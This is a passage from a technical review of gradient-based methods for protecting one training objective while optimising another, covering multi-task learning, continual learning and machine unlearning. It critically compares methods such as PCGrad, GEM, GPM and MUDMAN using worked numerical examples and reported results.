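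Larger samples reduce the shrinkage toward zero if the gradients are averaged before the cosine is computed. Averaging gradients from 100 batches cuts the squared length of the noise to 0.99 and gives a cosine of about -0.25. Averaging 100 separate cosines gives a steadier estimate, but of -0.005. Mueller and colleagues (2024) averaged cosines over 200 batches, which reduces the scatter but not the shrinkage. Jiang and colleagues used batches of 48 images, so their near-zero cosines could come from unrelated tasks or from noise.

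These experiments therefore test the cosine one batch at a time, as methods like PCGrad use it. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the underlying conflict between the objectives matters.

### When the two losses share no examples

Zhang and Cheng (2026) argue in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* that gradients show how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. They trained networks to predict several properties of molecules at once. For each pair of properties, they compared the cosine between the gradients with the correlation between the labels. For example, the labels for two side effects are correlated if drugs that cause one tend to cause the other.

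On SIDER, which records 27 categories of side effect for 1,427 drugs, every drug has a label for every category. Across the 351 pairs of categories, the gradient cosines had a correlation of 0.94 with the label correlations. Zhang and Cheng then reduced the overlap, meaning the share of molecules in either task that have labels for both. The correlation fell from 0.79 at full overlap to 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. (Their text describes this as a test on SIDER, but the detailed results cover only 66 pairs, so they probably come from another dataset.)

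The 0.94 measures agreement with the labels, not whether joint training does harm. The decline is also hard to interpret, because the label correlations used for comparison were estimated from the shared molecules. With fewer shared molecules, these estimates become unreliable too, and Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this.

They also claim to prove that gradients carry no information about the relationship between tasks when the overlap is zero, which is too strong. If one large dataset is split at random into two halves, and the halves are treated as two tasks for the same network, they share no examples, but their gradients will point in almost the same direction, correctly indicating that the tasks are the same. Separate datasets are harder to compare because their inputs usually differ as well as their objectives, and the cosine mixes the two differences.

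Shared examples also change what the cosine measures, because the noise in the two gradients is no longer independent. In the earlier example, suppose both gradients come from the same batch and their noise has a correlation of 0.1. The noise then adds 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 to the dot product, raising it to 9.4, and the measured cosine is about +0.09 instead of -0.005. The true gradients still conflict, but the gradients on individual examples often have a positive dot product. This may be why cosines from shared examples follow label correlations so closely. Large independent batches are better for predicting how a step will affect the protected loss on new data from the same source.

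Zhang and Cheng tested harm separately, on the 12 toxicity measurements in Tox21. For each of the 66 pairs of measurements, they trained one network on both tasks and compared it with two single-task networks. The gradient cosine correlated with the benefit of joint training at 0.71, which supports the claim that gradients predict transfer. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%.

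Here the ranking of the pairs was informative, but the boundary between help and harm was not clearly at zero. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, gives a clearer example of harm without conflict. One network learned to predict alloys' electrical resistance, their hardness and whether they form a glass. The angles between the gradients were 66 to 75 degrees (cosines of about 0.26 to 0.41), so by the usual definition they did not conflict. Joint training still reduced the share of variation explained from 90% to 84% for resistance and from 83% to 72% for hardness. No alloy had more than one of the three measurements, so the gradients for different properties always came from different alloys.

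Fine-tuning for safety normally has the same problem. The safety examples might be harmful requests with short refusals, while a customer's data might be programming questions with long answers. The two sets share no prompts, and they differ in subject, length and format as well as in the behaviour they teach. A negative cosine could mean that the customer's data teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, or only that it teaches the model to write longer answers. A cosine near zero could mean that the data is harmless, or that the two sets have too little in common for the comparison to be useful.

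The overlap problem affects this kind of interpretation more than the first-order test itself. If the gradients are accurate, their dot product predicts how the next small step will change the loss on the safety examples, whether or not the two datasets share prompts. It doesn't explain why the loss will change or predict what will happen on other harmful requests.

A fairer comparison would keep the prompts fixed and vary only the responses. Yi and colleagues' measurements are partly controlled, since the safety examples stayed the same while the share of harmful user data rose. This makes the fall in the cosine more informative than any single value. But harmful prompts resemble the safety prompts more than harmless prompts do, so some of the fall may come from the prompts rather than the responses.

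### Does removing conflict help?

Two critiques from 2022 compared conflict-removing methods with better-tuned versions of ordinary training. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) used the unweighted sum of the losses. They added standard techniques from single-task training, including weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and early stopping. For the simulated robot tasks in Meta-World, they also put the rewards of different tasks on a common scale.

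None of the specialised methods tested, including MGDA, PCGrad and GradDrop, consistently beat the plain sum on three image datasets or on Meta-World. On Meta-World's 10-task benchmark, the large advantage that earlier papers reported for PCGrad disappeared. On the 50-task benchmark, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher than the plain sum's. Each 50-task run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop. On CelebA, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum. The CelebA accuracies came from only three runs per method, so the comparison could have missed small differences.

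Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by limiting overfitting. When they removed dropout and weight decay on CelebA, the plain sum overfitted sooner than the other methods, but stopping training early was enough to match them. They also found that a random mask that ignored gradient signs gave nearly the same results as GradDrop, which fits the coin-flip control in the original GradDrop paper.

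Mueller and colleagues (2024) found that specialised methods did stop some tasks from reaching as low a training loss, but those weren't reliably the tasks whose test performance improved. Limiting overfitting is therefore at best a partial explanation of the improvement.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights in the sum of task losses instead of fixing them at one. They trained models to translate English into two languages, starting with French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and tried six learning rates for each share, then plotted the curve of best available trade-offs between the two languages. MGDA, PCGrad and the other specialised methods landed at different points on this curve, so a fixed weighting could reproduce each of their trade-offs.

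Theory predicts this for convex losses, where every Pareto optimal point minimises some weighted sum of the losses, so no method can beat a well-chosen set of weights. Neural network losses aren't convex, but the experiments suggest that this made little practical difference here. In most runs, the specialised methods barely changed their task weights during training. Batch noise may be one reason, at least for PCGrad, because it can bring the measured cosine close to zero, where a projection hardly changes the update.

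With French and Romanian, a fixed weighting did better than every specialised method on both languages. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French, so the main problem was overfitting on Romanian. The specialised methods made the overfitting worse by giving the two languages nearly equal weight.

Much of the published advantage of specialised methods may come from how researchers tuned and scored them. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across just three learning rates as across random seeds, so repeating runs with different seeds can make a comparison look much more reliable than it is. On CelebA, the weighted sum had an error of 8.73% on validation data and 9.23% on test data, while PCGrad had errors of 8.89% and 9.35%. The difference between validation and test error was larger than the difference between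 methods. Many published figures look more like validation results, which helps explain why papers disagree so much about this benchmark.

The choice of optimiser can matter just as much. Liu and colleagues introduced CAGrad with a toy problem on which the plain sum gets stuck. Elich and colleagues reran the problem with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. At the original learning rate of 0.001, CAGrad reached the minimum from every starting point and the plain sum didn't. At 0.1, both succeeded, and the plain sum was faster, taking at most 709 steps compared with at most 802 for CAGrad.

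The two critiques differ on how much tuning the sum needs. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient on Cityscapes, but Xin and colleagues found that the weights mattered a lot there, because the scene-labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth-estimation loss. In most of their best models, the labelling loss had less than a fifth of the total weight.

Kang's alloy results provide some evidence in favour of removing conflict. With PCGrad, the jointly trained network explained 86% of the variation in hardness, compared with 83% for a separate network. If PCGrad caused the gain, some batches must have conflicted even though the typical angles were below 90 degrees, because PCGrad acts only when the measured cosine is negative. But the baseline used fixed weights based on the amount of data for each property. A sum with weights tuned for accuracy might have done as well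 as PCGrad, and only 120 alloys were available to test hardness.

Despite the critiques, specialised methods may still be useful where tuning takes too much computation. Xin and colleagues trained 54 models to trace each trade-off curve, and they acknowledge that such a search is often impractical. A method that finds an acceptable compromise in one run could be worth the extra computation. But the same computing power can also be used to train a larger model. Computing separate gradients cut the translation model's training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained on an ordinary weighted sum at about that slower speed, did better on both languages.

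Even the largest translation model in these older experiments had only 187 million parameters, so the results can't establish how conflict behaves in current language models. But a method that uses gradient conflict to protect an objective should still be compared with a weighted sum of the target and protected losses, with the loss weights and learning rate tuned equally well. That baseline requires data for the protected objective throughout training, which isn't always available.

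## How does continual learning protect earlier abilities?

A network that learns one task after another often loses its earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Each training step follows the gradient of the current data, which carries no information about tasks whose data are gone. The conflict is also one-sided. The network has already learned the old tasks, so the aim is only to keep their losses from rising. They act as constraints, and the new task is the target. (OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), applies the same idea to safety training.)

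Continual learning methods assume that most of the old data is unavailable, and they differ mainly in what they store instead.

### GEM

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced, stores a small sample of examples from each old task. At every step it computes the new task's gradient g and, from the stored examples, a gradient g_k for each old task k. If g conflicts with none of them, GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise GEM solves a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints:

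minimise over g̃: ½‖g̃ - g‖², subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

GEM makes the smallest change to the gradient that removes every conflict. It handles all the constraints together, so unlike PCGrad, it can't reintroduce a conflict it has just removed.

In this form the program has one unknown per weight, more than a million for the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100. An equivalent form has only one unknown per old task. It writes the solution as

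g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k, with every v_k ≥ 0

and chooses the multipliers v_k that make g̃ as short as possible. With 20 tasks there are at most 19 unknowns. The slow part is computing a separate gradient for every old task at every step.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM on 20 tasks, each made by rotating the handwritten digits in MNIST by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 86%, compared with 53% for ordinary sequential training. Accuracy on earlier tasks rose by about 5 points as the model learned later ones, which is possible because GEM's constraints allow the loss on an earlier task to fall. On CIFAR-100, storing more examples raised accuracy substantially, from 49% with 200 examples to 65% with 5,120.

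### A-GEM

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with a single one. Averaged GEM (A-GEM) draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks and computes one gradient, g_ref. If g · g_ref is negative, it uses

g̃ = g - (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref

A-GEM uses the projection from the four-weight example, with the old tasks' average loss as the protected objective. It needs one extra gradient per step, however many old tasks there are. Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster than GEM, but in their timings it was 7 times faster on MNIST and 12 times faster on CIFAR-100. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy, with A-GEM at 89.1% and GEM at 89.5% on MNIST, and A-GEM at 62.3% and GEM at 61.2% on CIFAR-100.

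A-GEM can harm an old task because it checks the new gradient only against the average of the old tasks' gradients. Suppose the new gradient is (2, 1, -1, 3) and two old tasks have gradients (1, -1, -1, -1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The new gradient's dot products with them are -1 and 3, so its dot product with their average is 1. Because this is positive, A-GEM takes the plain step, which raises the first old task's loss. GEM would project the new gradient first because it checks each old task separately.

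On the stored CIFAR-100 examples, the most-forgotten task lost 15 points of accuracy with A-GEM and only 5 with GEM. But on test images, it lost 15 points with A-GEM and 14 with GEM. GEM's stricter guarantee for each task apparently did little to reduce forgetting on images outside its memory.

### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) stores gradients instead of examples, which avoids keeping private data. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) use gradients of the network's outputs rather than its loss. By the chain rule, the loss gradient on an example is the output gradient multiplied by the prediction error. Once the network fits an example well, the error and the loss gradient are both close to zero, even though some weight changes would still alter the prediction a great deal.

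After each task, Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) takes up to 200 examples and computes the gradient of the correct class's score for each one. The Gram-Schmidt procedure turns these gradients into perpendicular directions by subtracting from each gradient its components along the earlier directions. While training on later tasks, OGD removes any component of the new gradient along the stored directions.

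Each stored direction contains one number for every weight in the model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that memory and computation per step both grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing 200 gradients at two bytes per number would take 2.8 terabytes for each task.

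The stored gradients also go out of date. They were computed at the end of the old task, and they approximate the current gradients well only while the weights stay close to their values at that point. Farajtabar and colleagues found that this makes OGD sensitive to the learning rate. In their tests, OGD clearly beat A-GEM when each task had different digits to recognise, but the two were about equal overall when each task shuffled the pixels differently.

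### Why a linear layer can keep its old outputs exactly

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the output for an old input becomes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The output stays exactly the same if ΔWx = 0, that is, if every row of ΔW is perpendicular to x. This holds for a step of any size because it isn't a first-order approximation.

The gradient of a layer's weight matrix for one example is the error at the layer's output multiplied by the transposed input, δxᵀ, so every row is a multiple of that example's input. An update on a new example therefore doesn't change the layer's output for earlier inputs that are perpendicular to the new one. If they aren't perpendicular, it's enough to remove the part of each gradient row that lies in the span of the earlier inputs.

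Suppose a layer has three weights and one output. The old input is (1, 1, 0), the new input is (1, 0, 1), and the error on the new example is 1, so the gradient is (1, 0, 1). Subtracting half of the old input from the gradient gives (0.5, -0.5, 1). This has a dot product of zero with the old input, so the update doesn't change the layer's output for that input. Its dot product with the new input is 1.5, compared with 2 for the original gradient, so this protection reduces progress on the new example by a quarter.

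In a deep network, each layer's input is the previous layer's output. If every layer's update is perpendicular to all of that layer's old inputs, the first layer's outputs for those inputs don't change, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the last layer. This guarantee fails if the protection is incomplete in any layer. For example, a small change in the first layer's outputs gives the second layer slightly different inputs, which its own protection may not cover, and the errors can build up through the network.

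### Gradient Projection Memory

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, turned this argument into a method, GPM. After each task:

1. Pass 100 to 300 training examples through the network and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Remove the parts of those inputs that lie in directions already stored.
3. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the inputs' squared length they account for.
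4. Store the top directions, enough to cover a chosen share of the total, usually 95% to over 99%.

On later tasks, GPM removes the part of each layer's gradient that lies in the stored subspace. The share in step 4 is below 100% because real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, and protecting all of those directions would stop the network from learning. Leaving some directions unprotected is one reason the protection is approximate in practice.

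A layer with n inputs needs at most n stored directions of n numbers each, so memory has a fixed limit however many tasks arrive. The limit can still be large, at about seven times the number of weights for Saha and colleagues' small digit network.

The methods were compared on ten tasks, each with the pixels of MNIST digits shuffled differently. Replay, the simplest alternative, trains on a mixture of new and stored examples.

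| Method | What it stores | Average accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Examples | 83.4% | 1,639 |
| A-GEM | Examples | 83.6% | 445 |
| Replay | Examples | 87.2% | 259 |
| OGD | Output gradients | 82.6% | 1,658 |
| GPM | Directions of layer inputs | 93.9% | 245 |

Training on all ten tasks together gave 96.7%. GPM's lead comes from its own paper, but Saha and colleagues had no reason to favour replay. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had rejected replay because they expected the network to overfit the stored examples, but it beat both GEM and A-GEM in this comparison, and A-GEM again on three harder image benchmarks. As in multi-task learning, adding the losses was a stronger baseline than the conflict-based methods.

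### The protected subspace fills up

Each new task adds directions to GPM's memory, and the layer can no longer learn in those directions. In one run on the shuffled digits, the second layer had 100 inputs and therefore 100 possible directions. The first task used 60 of them, the second brought the total to 82, and the third to 93. After the sixth task, all 100 were taken and the layer could not change again. The network could still learn later tasks because its other layers had unused directions.

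Unrelated tasks use up the space faster. After training on five different image datasets, from house numbers to clothing, GPM had blocked 78% of the gradient space. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that no new learning is possible once the memory is full, so a fixed-size network can't learn hundreds of such tasks. Lowering the share in step 4 leaves more room but causes more forgetting.

A-GEM has no such limit, because it blocks at most one direction per step and only when there is a conflict. GPM and OGD block a stored direction whether or not there is a conflict, so they also discard changes that would help.

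For example, suppose the new gradient is again (2, 1, -1, 3), but the protected gradient is (1, 1, -1, 1). Their dot product is 7, and their cosine is about 0.90. A-GEM doesn't change the step, so the target loss falls at a rate of 15 and the protected loss at a rate of 7. Removing the shared component, as OGD does with its stored directions, leaves (0.25, -0.75, 0.75, 1.25). The protected loss then doesn't change at first order, and the target loss falls at a rate of only 2.75. This slowdown is greatest for closely related tasks, which have the most to gain from each other.

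A-GEM nevertheless forgot much more than GPM in Saha and colleagues' experiments. Unlike GPM, A-GEM has to distinguish updates that help earlier tasks from those that harm them, which requires an accurate gradient for the earlier tasks at every step. It has only a noisy estimate from a few stored examples, on which the loss may already be near zero.

### Continual fine-tuning of language models

For language models, the most important "old task" is pre-training, and its data are usually unavailable. Methods such as OGD can protect one fine-tuning task from the next, but without those data they have no pre-training gradients to store. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates these gradients from synthetic text. The method has the original model generate the text and tunes the prompt to find passages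 on which a trial step on the new task would do the most damage. Across six language models, this raised average accuracy by 3.5% and cut forgetting by 3.7% relative to the best earlier results.

Other methods use the weights themselves to choose which directions to protect. SVD splits a weight matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix amplifies input along that direction. *Sculpting Subspaces* (Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2025) protects the pairs with the largest singular values, on the assumption that they hold most of what the model has learned. The method's average accuracy was up to 7% higher than that of O-LoRA, which gives each task its own LoRA addition and keeps these additions perpendicular to one another.

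Subspace Tuning, introduced in *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), protects the top 99% of singular directions on both the input and output sides. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this leaves 41 unprotected directions on each side, so an update has only 41 × 41 = 1,681 free parameters out of 16.8 million.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, separately on science, finance, pathology and medicine. The table shows the average results across these four domains. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks covering science, knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

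| Method | Accuracy in the new domain | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.8% | -43.5 |
| Subspace Tuning | 75.7% | about -1.5 |
| Subspace Tuning, refreshed every 10 steps | 79.5% | -6.2 |

Refreshing means recomputing the protected directions from the current weights. This allows learning in new directions, but some of them overlap with directions the original model relied on. Refreshing raised performance in the new domain by 3.8 points but lowered general ability by nearly 5 points.

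Chavan and colleagues also tested the method on a sequence of tasks, training the model on finance, then pathology, then science. Ordinary fine-tuning on finance cut accuracy in the other two domains by 28 and 18 points, and finance accuracy later fell by 9 points. With Subspace Tuning, accuracy in all three domains stayed much closer to the levels reached in training.

In one case, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, still had too little free space to learn the science task, so Chavan and colleagues lowered the protected share to 90%. General ability then fell by 5.7 points, about the same as the 5.5 points lost with ordinary fine-tuning.

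Subspace Tuning doesn't measure gradient conflict, and it lacks the exact guarantee of the linear-layer argument. An old input can have a component along a weak singular direction, and changing the weights along that direction changes the output. In a test on a much smaller model, one variant kept every change within the free directions but still raised the loss on unrelated sentences by 3.28, compared with 0.13 for the version Chavan and colleagues adopted. The two differed in how the optimiser scaled the steps, so the size of a change matters as well as its direction.

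The comparison may also overstate the method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning. Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that the best learning rate may differ between the two methods and that they have not yet compared fully tuned versions. Gentler fine-tuning might have avoided part of the severe 43-point loss.

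## Can sign agreement pick the weights for unlearning?

Unlike continual learning, which is meant to keep everything a model has learned, unlearning has to remove the influence of the forget set without changing behaviour on the retain set. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large network takes far too much compute, so most methods adjust the existing weights to approximate that result.

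A model can appear to meet both demands and still hold the knowledge. If a little further training, called relearning, brings the old behaviour straight back, unlearning only suppressed it. Sondej and colleagues tried dozens of components of unlearning methods on small language models. Almost all could raise the forget loss, but relearning typically undid the increase immediately.

They hypothesize that unlearning switches off the neurons that pass some knowledge on. Training can change a weight only if an error signal reaches it from the output, so further unlearning would not change the weights behind those neurons. The knowledge would remain dormant, and relearning would only have to switch the neurons back on. This fits the speed at which the knowledge returns.

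### SalUn and its control masks

One approach is to change only the weights that matter most to the forget set. *SalUn* (2023) computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, selects the half of the weights with the largest gradients, positive or negative, and freezes the rest. It then trains the selected weights on forget examples with random wrong labels and retain examples with correct labels. In its image-classification tests, this method did better than all the other unlearning baselines.

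The size of a forget gradient doesn't indicate how a step will affect the retain loss. In the four-weight example, the target gradient is (2, 1, -1, 3) and the protected gradient is (1, -1, -1, -1). A mask that keeps the two largest target entries keeps the first and fourth weights, and the gradients conflict most on the fourth. A target step on those two weights raises the protected loss at a rate of 1, the same as the unmasked step. A step with the sign mask lowers that loss at a rate of 3. SalUn therefore relies on the retain examples in its training loss, not its mask, to protect the retain set.

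It isn't clear that the mask helps with forgetting either. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (July 2026) compared the mask with several control masks in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, and made it forget one class at a time, using the same starting weights, loss and training schedule for each of the main masks. One control updated a random half of the weights, and another updated all of them. A third chose weights by Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in each weight alters the model's output probabilities.

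With each of these masks, the CIFAR-10 classifier stopped predicting the forgotten class altogether. Habbati and colleagues then tested whether the class was still recognisable inside the network. They averaged the internal features of five images from the forgotten class and checked how many other images of that class lay closest to this average. The table gives the results over ten classes and three random seeds.

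| Model | Recovery on CIFAR-10 | Recovery on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Early layers only | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn's mask did no better than a random one, and every method left the class it was meant to forget almost as recognisable as before. The random mask is a more useful control than the Fisher mask, which shared more than 90% of its weights with SalUn's.

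Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to gradient concentration. On CIFAR-10, the later layers and the final classifier held about 92% of the squared length of the forget gradient before any masking. Updating a random half of the weights therefore still mostly changes the same part of the network. To test this, they froze the last block of layers and the classifier and updated only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the class still fell to 4% or less, so forgetting at the output doesn't depend on updating the layers where the gradient is concentrated. On CIFAR-100, however, this update left the class much more recognisable, at 59.0%. The location of the update mattered there, so the explanation in the paper's title is only partly right.

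They also argue, less convincingly, that SalUn selects much the same weights whichever class it has to forget. By their own figures, the masks for two different classes share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% for two random halves. Masks this different could be specific to their classes or mostly reflect noise. Comparing masks from two samples of the same class would help to tell which.

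The study covers one architecture and small images, and none of its main masks uses the sign of the retain gradient. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) is more favourable to selection in language models. It concludes that resistance to relearning depends on which weights move, and that the total distance they move is not enough to predict it. Its method chooses weights by contrasting their importance for the forget and retain data, so it uses information that SalUn's mask leaves out.

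### MUDMAN

Sondej and colleagues' method, MUDMAN, uses both gradients and also tries to reach dormant knowledge. It keeps two models, the main model and a copy called the adversary, which plays the part of someone trying to relearn the forgotten material. Training repeats these steps:

1. At regular intervals, replace the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model.
2. Compute the retain gradient g_r on a new batch and add it to a running average, r ← μr + (1 - μ)g_r, where μ is between 0 and 1. Take an ordinary training step on the main model using r.
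3. Train the adversary for one step on the forget set, so that it recovers what the main model has lost.
4. Compute the gradient u of the unlearning loss at the adversary's weights, and divide it by its length.
5. Apply the mask below, and subtract a multiple of the result from the main model's weights.

The mask, which Sondej and colleagues call Disruption Masking, is

update_i = u_i if sign(u_i) = sign(r_i), and 0 otherwise

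The adversary addresses dormant knowledge, because relearning switches the relevant neurons back on in the copy and lets the unlearning gradient reach the weights behind them. Dividing the unlearning gradient by its length keeps progress from slowing late in training, when the gradient shrinks. In a test on the smallest model, the forget loss after relearning was 4.80 without this normalisation and 8.51 with it.

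The running average makes the signs of the retain gradient more reliable. If the true gradient barely changes between steps and μ is 0.9, averaging cuts the noise variance to 1/19 of that of a single batch. Sondej and colleagues also tried averaging the unlearning gradient and found that it didn't help. It seems more important to estimate accurately what damages the retain set than what damages the forget set.

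MUDMAN changes the first MLP layers, or the gating matrices in models that have them. These matrices feed the function that turns a neuron on or off. Sondej and colleagues suggest that changing them works best because a neuron that is off receives no gradient, which blocks relearning. This is hard to reconcile with their account of dormant knowledge, in which the same lack of gradient explains why knowledge survives. An inactive neuron can come back on if relearning changes earlier layers, so switching it off may delay relearning without removing any knowledge.

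The paper's claim that the mask makes all updates non-disruptive is true only to first order, and only for the retain gradient as measured. The running average r mixes gradients from earlier weights and from a limited number of batches, so its signs can differ from those of the true retain gradient. There is no matching guarantee for forgetting, because u comes from the adversary's weights and a step along it may not raise the main model's forget loss.

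Sondej and colleagues used three language models, with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters. The first task was to unlearn Python code while retaining Wikipedia text, and the second was to unlearn molecular biology while retaining a broad mixture of text. For the second task, they also measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge.

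Each method had an automated search over its settings, with hundreds of trials. Each trial consisted of unlearning followed by a fixed amount of relearning. The search minimized performance on the forget set after relearning and rejected any trial where the retain loss rose by more than 0.05, which corresponds to a fall of about 5% in the typical probability of the correct token. In the WMDP experiments, the limit was instead a drop of one percentage point on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with its biology and health questions removed.

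This comparison is demanding because a method can't win by making the model forget more while damaging its other abilities. MUDMAN beat TAR, an earlier method that also trains against an adversary, in every case, and the paper reports a 40% improvement. However, Sondej and colleagues adapted TAR for these tests, using a single training loop and leaving out its first stage, which scrambles the model's internal representations. The result therefore doesn't show how MUDMAN compares with the complete method.

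In ablations that remove one component at a time, the sign mask accounts for most of the gain over TAR. The adversary and the normalisation clearly helped on WMDP-Bio, but they didn't help in every setting on the other measures. These tests compare the sign mask with no mask, but not with a random mask of the same size, the control that badly weakened the case for SalUn.

One rejected variant ranked weights by how much changing them would damage the forget set and how little it would damage the retain set, then changed only the top-ranked share. Changing about half of the weights worked best. Sondej and colleagues preferred the sign rule because it also selects about half of the weights and needs no tuning. Another rejected variant located the unwanted weights only once, before unlearning began. It worked about as well as the full method at first, but the selection later went out of date.

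They only partly succeeded in unlearning a tendency, as opposed to a skill or a body of knowledge. When they tried to unlearn cruel answers to questions about animals, the sign mask helped somewhat and the adversary didn't help. All of these tests used fine-tuning to bring the behaviour back, and they had searched for settings that resisted that same procedure. Other ways of recovering the behaviour, such as jailbreak prompts, might give different results.

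### How often do two noisy signs truly agree?

MUDMAN's mask keeps about half of the weights, which is the share that would match if the signs of the two gradients were unrelated. Some or all of the matches may therefore be accidental, though this doesn't prove that they are.

Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, answer it with a statistical model. They start by writing unlearning as a constrained problem:

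minimise U(w), subject to C(w) ≤ 0

U is the unlearning loss, and C is the rise in the retain loss since unlearning began. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard requirements for a constrained optimum, say that at a solution ∇U = -λ∇C for some λ ≥ 0. For each weight i, it follows that

∇U_i × ∇C_i = -λ(∇C_i)² ≤ 0

If a weight's two gradient entries have the same sign, a small change to that weight can improve both losses, so the model isn't yet at a solution. The AND mask, which Parascandolo and colleagues introduced to find patterns shared across environments, changes only these weights.

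A sign mask can block every weight even when a safe update exists. Suppose ∇U is (2, 1) and ∇C is (-1, -3). The signs differ for both weights, so the mask blocks both. But projecting ∇U orthogonally to ∇C gives the direction (1.5, -0.5), and a step against it lowers U at a rate of 2.5 without changing C to first order.

Dine and colleagues call an update Δ feasible if it raises neither loss to first order, meaning that neither Δ · ∇U nor Δ · ∇C is positive. A masked step along any weighted sum of the two gradients is feasible when the gradients are exact, but may not be when they are computed from batches.

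Their model treats each measured entry as the true entry plus independent Gaussian noise. Let z_U and z_C be the two measured entries, each divided by the standard deviation of its noise, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The probability that the true entries have the same sign is

P = Φ(z_U)Φ(z_C) + (1 - Φ(z_U))(1 - Φ(z_C))

The first term is the probability that both true entries are positive, and the second is the probability that both are negative. If both measured entries are positive and equally far from zero, the formula gives:

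| Distance from zero (standard deviations) | Probability of true agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.96 |

A precisely measured entry can't make up for a poorly measured one. At distances of 2 and 0.2, the probability is only 0.58. The formula also somewhat overestimates the probability, because it assumes that large true entries are as likely as small ones before any measurement. If most true entries are close to zero, the probability of agreement is lower than the formula gives.

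Dine and colleagues computed the probability that the gradient signs agreed for each weight of VGG16, an image classifier, during unlearning. The signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights and probably disagreed for another quarter. For the remaining half, the probability was near chance. A plain sign mask treats a match in that half the same as a match that is certain.

The retain gradient is especially prone to this problem. Dine and colleagues note that it is close to zero at the start, because the model has already trained on the retain data. Its entries are then small compared with the noise. More data can reduce the noise. But at an exact minimum of the retain loss, the gradient is zero, and the damage a step does depends only on curvature.

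They propose two alternatives to the plain AND mask. The first keeps a weight if P is above a threshold p. At p = 0.5 this is the same as the AND mask. Their experiments use a looser default of 0.3, which keeps nearly all the uncertain weights, including some that are more likely to conflict than to agree. The second, the focus vector, drops nothing and multiplies each weight's update by its P.

The experiments covered 360 configurations of image classifiers, combining five masking choices (including no mask), three unlearning methods, two architectures, two datasets, and two kinds of forget set, each in three sizes. The table shows two of the settings. In both, the forget set is a random tenth of the training data. The forget gap is the model's accuracy on the forget set minus that of a model retrained without that data, so zero is ideal.

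| Mask | Forget gap, random labels (points) | Test accuracy, random labels | Forget gap, gradient ascent (points) | Test accuracy, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 92.8% | 3.1 | 94.8% |
| SalUn | 4.7 | 92.8% | 2.7 | 94.5% |
| AND mask | 2.3 | 92.2% | -46.1 | 76.0% |
| Threshold, p = 0.3 | 0.5 | 91.7% | 0.4 | 93.2% |
| Focus vector | 0.4 | 91.7% | 0.1 | 93.4% |

SalUn's mask again made almost no difference. The looser masks brought the forget gap close to zero in both settings but lowered test accuracy by one to two points. The AND mask helped with random labels but did severe damage with gradient ascent.

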